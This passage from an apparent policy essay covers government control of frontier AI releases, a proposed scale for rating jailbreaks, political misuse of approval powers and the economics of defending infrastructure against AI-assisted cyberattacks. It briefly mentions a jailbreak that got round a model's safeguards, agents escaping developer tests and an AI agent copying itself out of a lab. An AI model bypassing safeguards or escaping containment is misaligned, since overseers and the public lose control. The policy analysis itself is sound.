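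Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court, which makes it harder for officials to act arbitrarily. But the Commission has no intelligence service, so it depends on member states for secret information, and access to such information is one of the best reasons for government control. The AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

### Secret standards and scarce expertise

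A developer can't easily build a model to meet a threshold that its engineers aren't allowed to know, and the public can't tell whether officials apply it consistently. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, is among those who have pressed the government to explain its framework.

Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer who saw them could train a model to do badly on them, and an attacker could learn what the government fears most. That reason doesn't apply to the deadlines, the kinds of ability tested or the right to appeal, which could be public in the way a school exam's syllabus is.

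The word "cybersecurity" adds to the uncertainty. According to Anthropic, the Amazon bypass was essentially a request for Fable to read some code and fix any flaws, which programmers ask of AI models every day. If that counts as a dangerous hacking ability, almost every good programming model has it. Officials need to distinguish between finding a minor flaw and taking over a power company's network.

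Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have proposed a scale that would help. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

1. How much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do.
2. How many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little work it takes to turn the result into a real attack.
4. How easily other people could discover or obtain the technique.

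The first criterion measures uplift, and on Anthropic's evidence the Amazon bypass would have scored close to zero. The scale is sensible, but it would be strange for regulated companies to write the standard by themselves. CAISI could test the scale on past jailbreaks and change it where the scores seem too lenient.

Critics also doubt that governments can hire people who understand frontier models, given what developers pay, but governments can clearly build some expertise. AISI has produced several of the best public measurements of hacking ability, and CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. CAISI belongs to the same department that ordered the shutdown, but the order included no technical details, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI's experts saw the Amazon report before the order was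 issued. A law could require CAISI's written opinion before any order takes effect, or within a few days in an emergency.

A regulator that borrows staff and computing power from Anthropic may find it awkward to rule against the company. Mandatory fees on all developers would give the government the same resources without making it dependent on one company's goodwill.

### Favourites and grudges

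A government that can approve models can use that power to reward its friends. Conner imagines a president giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats. Or the president might hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, perhaps a rival in which the president's family had invested. If the rules were secret, outsiders might not find out.

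Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* includes the view that this had already happened to Anthropic, and that the government wasn't very worried about Fable and was mainly continuing a feud. Trump's view of the danger somewhat supports the idea that worry wasn't the motive. Lau and colleagues note that in September he dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax", though he signed a safety accord with the companies later that month.

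The evidence for a grudge is mixed. The government also delayed a model from OpenAI, which had a better relationship with the Pentagon. It also seems to have asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily before ordering it to, as Bove cites a Politico report that the company had resisted such requests. Conner, a strong critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same.

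Better procedures would make the motive less important. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is fair, transparent and based on technical facts.

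The Constitution may require some of this. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections. The Supreme Court set out such protections in 1965, when it required film censors to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that a film was not protected speech. A similar rule for AI might let the government stop a release immediately but make the order lapse after two weeks unless a judge extended it. Under such a rule, Commerce would have had to defend the Fable order in court before the end of June. Secrecy needn't prevent a review, because judges already examine secret evidence when they approve surveillance of suspected spies.

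### When the state wants fewer safeguards

Officials may also want fewer restrictions on a model than its developer does. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company objected to contract language that would have let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which limits how defence contractors and military agencies can use its products. In June, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth refused to remove the label, leaving the matter to a federal court.

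A serious argument for the government's position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and that a private firm shouldn't decide how a country defends itself. But Anthropic's refusal didn't leave the Pentagon without a supplier, because OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic. By applying the label, the government went beyond choosing another supplier and showed other developers what could happen if they insisted on similar limits.

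The NSA has a different conflict, because it protects American computers but also breaks into foreign ones, and unrepaired software flaws are very useful for breaking in. It reportedly kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for more than five years, along with a tool for exploiting it called EternalBlue. After hackers stole the tool and published it in 2017, other attackers used it in the NotPetya attack and in WannaCry, which disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. A government agency thus created a national security externality, since it gained intelligence from the flaw while hospitals and companies around the world suffered much of the damage.

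The NSA now decides which AI models have dangerous hacking abilities. It is well qualified, but it might see a model that finds software flaws as an opportunity as well as a threat. Giving the final decision to a body that neither buys models nor spies with them would reduce this conflict of interest. The NSA could still supply tests and intelligence. Congress made a similar separation when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission.

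### A record of decisions

A good record of officials' decisions could help show whether they judge risk better than companies do. The record would have to include both mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals, because a regulator can look safe by blocking everything.

If one new model in twenty had a flaw that would cost society $10 billion, officials who caught 60 percent of the dangerous models would save society an average of $300 million per model reviewed. If the companies would have caught half of those flaws themselves, the officials would add only $150 million. They would then do more harm than good if holding back a harmless model for three months cost $500 million and they held back more than about 32 percent of harmless models.

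Nobody knows any of these numbers for frontier AI. To estimate them, the company and the officials would each have to write down forecasts before a release, without seeing the other's. They could forecast many small things about each model, such as how many steps of a simulated attack it will complete, how soon somebody will find a universal jailbreak, and how often criminals will use the model in the next six months. There are too few releases to learn much from asking only whether each model will cause a disaster. With the smaller questions, it should be clear after a few dozen models whose forecasts were closer.

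A decision to block a model is harder to judge than a decision to release one, because nobody sees what the blocked model would have done. Researchers can learn something from open-weight models, which tend to match closed ones soon after. If officials block a model because they think it would let criminals attack small hospitals, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears five months later, researchers can check whether the attacks follow. Hospitals may have improved their defences in the meantime, so a few months without attacks wouldn't prove that the officials were wrong.

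The same delay could determine how long the government keeps its reasons secret. Once anyone can download a model as capable as the one officials restricted, most of the technical evidence no longer needs protection. Kimi K3.1 Pro has already matched Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks, so the government could probably release its technical case for the June order now, with intelligence sources removed. If that case described a danger that Anthropic had missed when comparing its model with others, it would be good evidence that officials knew something the company didn't.

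## Strengthening the systems at risk

Some people think the best way to reduce many of the losses is to protect the systems where they would occur. A government that blocks a dangerous model may gain only a few months before a comparable open-weight one appears, whereas a water company that takes its pumps' controllers off the internet gets longer-lasting protection, whichever model an attacker uses.

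In late July 2026 the FBI received reports of cyberattacks on water facilities in at least seven American states (Noyes, 2026, *America's Water Systems Are Under Attack. We Are Not Ready*). One attack affected a pump at the treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,800 people. The city's crew isolated the system, restored a backup and had the plant running again in about 90 minutes, without needing to know whether the attackers had used AI.

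### The cheapest precaution

Coase, who suggested that polluters and their victims might bargain, also pointed out that it usually takes two parties to produce a harm. Sparks from a railway engine burn a farmer's crops only if the farmer has planted them beside the track. The railway could fit a device to catch the sparks, or the farmer could leave a strip of land empty, and society is better off if the one who can prevent the fire more cheaply does so. Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), and lawyers now call the party who can prevent a harm most cheaply the "cheapest cost avoider."

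The party that takes a precaution need not pay for it, so choosing the cheapest precaution doesn't mean blaming the victim. If the cheapest way to stop an attack is to replace a hospital's old server, the developer could buy the server.

Suppose AI-assisted attacks on a country's water companies cause an expected loss of $100 million a year. A developer could spend $40 million a year on a filter that halves the loss. The water companies could spend $10 million a year to keep their controllers off the internet, which would cut the loss by 80 percent. If both act, the filter halves the remaining loss.

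| Precaution | Yearly cost | Remaining loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| Filter only | $40 million | $50 million | $90 million |
| Controllers offline only | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Both | $50 million | $10 million | $60 million |

Taking the controllers offline is the best choice, even if everyone agrees the developer is to blame. Once the water companies have done it, the filter saves only another $10 million.

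But a filter also protects people outside the water industry. If it saved hospitals, banks and everyone else another $60 million, it would be worth $70 million, and society should want both precautions. If half the attackers used foreign open-weight models instead, the filter would be worth only $35 million, less than it costs. The offline controllers would still protect the water supply from those attackers.

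It is clearly cheaper for a developer to isolate its own tests than for every organisation on the internet to defend itself against an escaped agent. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that basic precautions during testing would likely have prevented this year's breaches of Hugging Face and the Australian health system's website.

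### Four plans and who would pay

Infrastructure can also fail because of AI that its operators installed themselves. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet. They have struggled with cyber threats ever since. A faulty AI model at a bank might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, but one that controls a utility could cut off power or water. As AI replaces workers, fewer people will be there to step in when it fails.

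Pendleton and colleagues want safeguards now, before changing the systems becomes too expensive. They think the AI boom can cover the cost, which implies that the companies building and installing AI would pay much of it. Those companies may not pay voluntarily. Suppose a manual override adds $200,000 to the price of a control system and reduces expected losses by $100,000 for the utility and $1 million for the town. The utility has no reason to order the override unless a regulator requires it.

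*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, makes a case for resilience that should appeal to people who care most about the national lead. Jackson expects damaging AI accidents to become routine, because complex, tightly connected systems sometimes fail however careful people are. Jackson therefore argues that a country should aim for the largest benefit from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents and attacks.

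For example, suppose two countries each gain $500 billion a year from advanced AI. The first loses $200 billion a year to accidents and attacks. The second starts two years later but loses $100 billion a year. Eight years after the first country started, the second has caught up in total net gains, and it then pulls ahead by $100 billion a year.

Jackson sees a role for individuals, companies, infrastructure operators and every level of government, so they would share the cost. Jackson's argument gives a company a reason to pay for resilience only against losses it would bear itself. Jackson deliberately leaves out how gains and losses are distributed within a country, but an externality is a problem with that distribution. The second country could still win the race even if its developers made all the gains and its hospitals suffered all the losses.

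Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants the government to protect the AI industry itself. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone* calls on the president to designate AI a critical infrastructure sector. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has proposed four tests for a new sector:

1. Its parts provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
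2. Disrupting it would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety.
3. Existing rules and institutions don't manage its risks adequately.
4. It would benefit from the coordination that comes with designation.

The second test is the hardest for AI to meet. ARI cites a 2024 survey in which 64 percent of federal employees used AI at least several times a week, but people can use a tool often and still manage without it for a few days. ARI's better argument is that a handful of companies build the models that other sectors rely on, so a flaw in one model could spread to everything built on it.

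*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that designation would give the industry access to federal services and resources, with CISA as the lead agency. ARI also wants Congress to allow security baselines for AI infrastructure and to fund research and the sharing of threat information. Taxpayers would pay for the research and coordination, while companies would presumably pay to meet the baselines. Without strict baselines, the public would mainly subsidise the security of some of the world's most valuable companies. Some subsidy might be justified, since outsiders would bear much of the harm from a stolen model, but a requirement could achieve the same protection at the companies' expense.

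OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October, focuses on the people who defend computer systems. It describes a "defender's window", a short period in which AI can give them an advantage over attackers. OpenAI wants governments to require developers, companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. Each would pay for its own security, while governments would encourage investment and strengthen public institutions.

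In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber models, training and technical help, which it hopes defenders will use within six months. It gives priority to essential services such as water and electricity, along with local governments, small banks and other organisations with little money for security. The help probably costs OpenAI less than $1 billion to provide and may win the company new customers, but it could still be valuable to a utility that would never have bought such tools.

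### Why defence is underprovided

The party that could prevent the harm most cheaply may have little reason to do so. A water company, like an AI developer, counts only its own losses from a failure, which may be much smaller than the town's.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a further problem of diffuse benefits and concentrated costs in shared defences. For example, if a monitoring service costs $5 million a year and saves 400 water companies $50,000 each, it is worth $20 million to them as a group, but no single company would pay for it. An organisation's security also depends on that of others, because a well-protected hospital can still be attacked through a careless supplier.

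Uncertainty makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites climate experiments in which players together had to contribute enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among players who wanted to cooperate. Nobody knows how much defence against AI is enough either. Companies may also prefer to keep their emergency plans vague, because a clear promise would limit their choices later.

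Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency plans. A public authority would describe possible crises, such as an AI agent that copies itself out of a laboratory. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each say in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority could then look for gaps and for plans that depend on one another. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

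One problem with the bond is that a company that promises very little is unlikely to lose it. Mengesha proposes rewarding better plans, for instance with government contracts or publicly funded computing power. The registry is meant to supplement prevention, which Mengesha accepts is still the better investment against existential risks. But even safeguards that work 99 percent of the time would fail about ten times in a thousand attacks.

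### Slow repairs and small staffs

Attackers can now exploit software flaws faster than many defenders can patch them. A group of Estonian officials, executives and academics report that the time between a flaw becoming public and somebody exploiting it has fallen from months to days, and sometimes hours (Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026), in *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*). A hospital that can update its machines only once a month may therefore be too late, even if a patch is available on the first day.

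Raieste and colleagues think that trying to match attackers' spending is unsustainable. Estonia has faced large cyberattacks since 2007, and their plan assumes that some will succeed. The government would decide which services must never fail, protect those first and set enforceable security standards. This is more realistic than trying to patch everything in time. Braham's backup also made a successful attack matter less.

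AI may also help defenders move faster. According to OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, defenders have an advantage because they can give a model direct access to their own code and can use frontier models while attackers rely on weaker open-weight ones. Saxe (2026) adds in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, where dedicated teams would monitor and block them. Saxe concludes that developers should make their best cyber models widely available and monitor them for abuse.

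Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is more cautious, warning in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. The Estonian paper suggests this is partly because defenders still have to be lawful, reliable and right. A defender whose agent crashes a pump has cut off the town's water, which may be what an attacker wanted to do.

Many operators also have nobody to run the tools. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* notes that hospitals, schools and water utilities often can't operate frontier cyber models. An OpenAI plan from April would reach them through security contractors. The plan makes sense, but a contractor with remote access to hundreds of utilities is an attractive target. In one security company's data, abuse of remote management tools was the largest threat to customers' devices, at 26 percent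 of detections.

State technology officials say they need more money, staff and training to protect water, energy and health care, according to Jones (2026), in *State authorities warn they lack resources to address cyber threat*. Several programmes now offer free help:

- A new group is helping water utilities in 26 states (Geller (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*).
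- The White House's Project Lifeline 250 offers assistance to hospitals in South Carolina (DiMolfetta (2026), in *White House takes Texas water cybersecurity model to rural hospitals*).
- DEF CON Franklin, a civil-society initiative, is seeking charitable grants to pay security companies to protect rural water systems (Geller (2026), in *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*).

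A rural water supply that might depend on charity is a sign of underprovision, and DEF CON Franklin's founder says the federal government ultimately needs to step in. A 2026 CyberScoop commentary, *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems*, recommends stronger defences for large utilities and hands-on help for small ones, with federal support for both. Hands-on help is probably what a town like Braham needs most. All of OpenAI's $1 billion, divided equally among America's roughly 50,000 community water systems, would give each one $20,000, and a utility without security staff might benefit more from a few visits by a technician.

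Some harms can't be undone. A hospital that restores its computers from a backup still can't take back patients' records that thieves have published. Better hospitals would save lives in an epidemic from an engineered virus, but many people might die before a vaccine was ready. A safeguard on the model may therefore be worthwhile against such harms even when good defences are in place.

### Charging developers for part of the cost

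If taxpayers pay for the defences, a developer can increase the need for them without paying for it. Suppose that releasing a model in January instead of July earns a developer an extra $100 million but forces infrastructure operators to spend $300 million more on hurried repairs. Society loses a net $200 million, yet the developer has a financial incentive to release early.

A $300 million charge for the early release would persuade the developer to wait. A fixed yearly contribution to a defence fund would pay for useful repairs but, like any flat charge, wouldn't affect when the developer releases the model. OpenAI's $1 billion offer is generous but has the same limitation, because the company chose the amount and doesn't have to pay more if its next model is more dangerous.

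The charge should cover only what the release adds to defenders' costs, which may be little if a foreign open-weight model would soon have made the same repairs necessary. The developer should also get credit for helping defenders, because a charge that ignored a model's benefits could delay the release of a model that does more good than harm. Officials would find both amounts hard to estimate, as they would with any tax on AI risk.

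Who receives the money also matters. If developers had to reimburse every hacked utility in full, utilities would have less reason to keep backups. Paying the money into a defence fund avoids this problem, because a careless utility still bears its own losses. It also removes the need to trace an attack to a particular model. But a town could take every reasonable precaution, suffer an attack anyway and get nothing. The fund could therefore compensate victims that had met a basic security standard, which would give utilities another reason to meet it.

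An American charge wouldn't apply to Moonshot or Zhipu, but the defences it paid for would also work against attackers using their models. American developers could fairly object to paying for dangers that foreign companies created, so taxpayers would have to cover that part of the cost.
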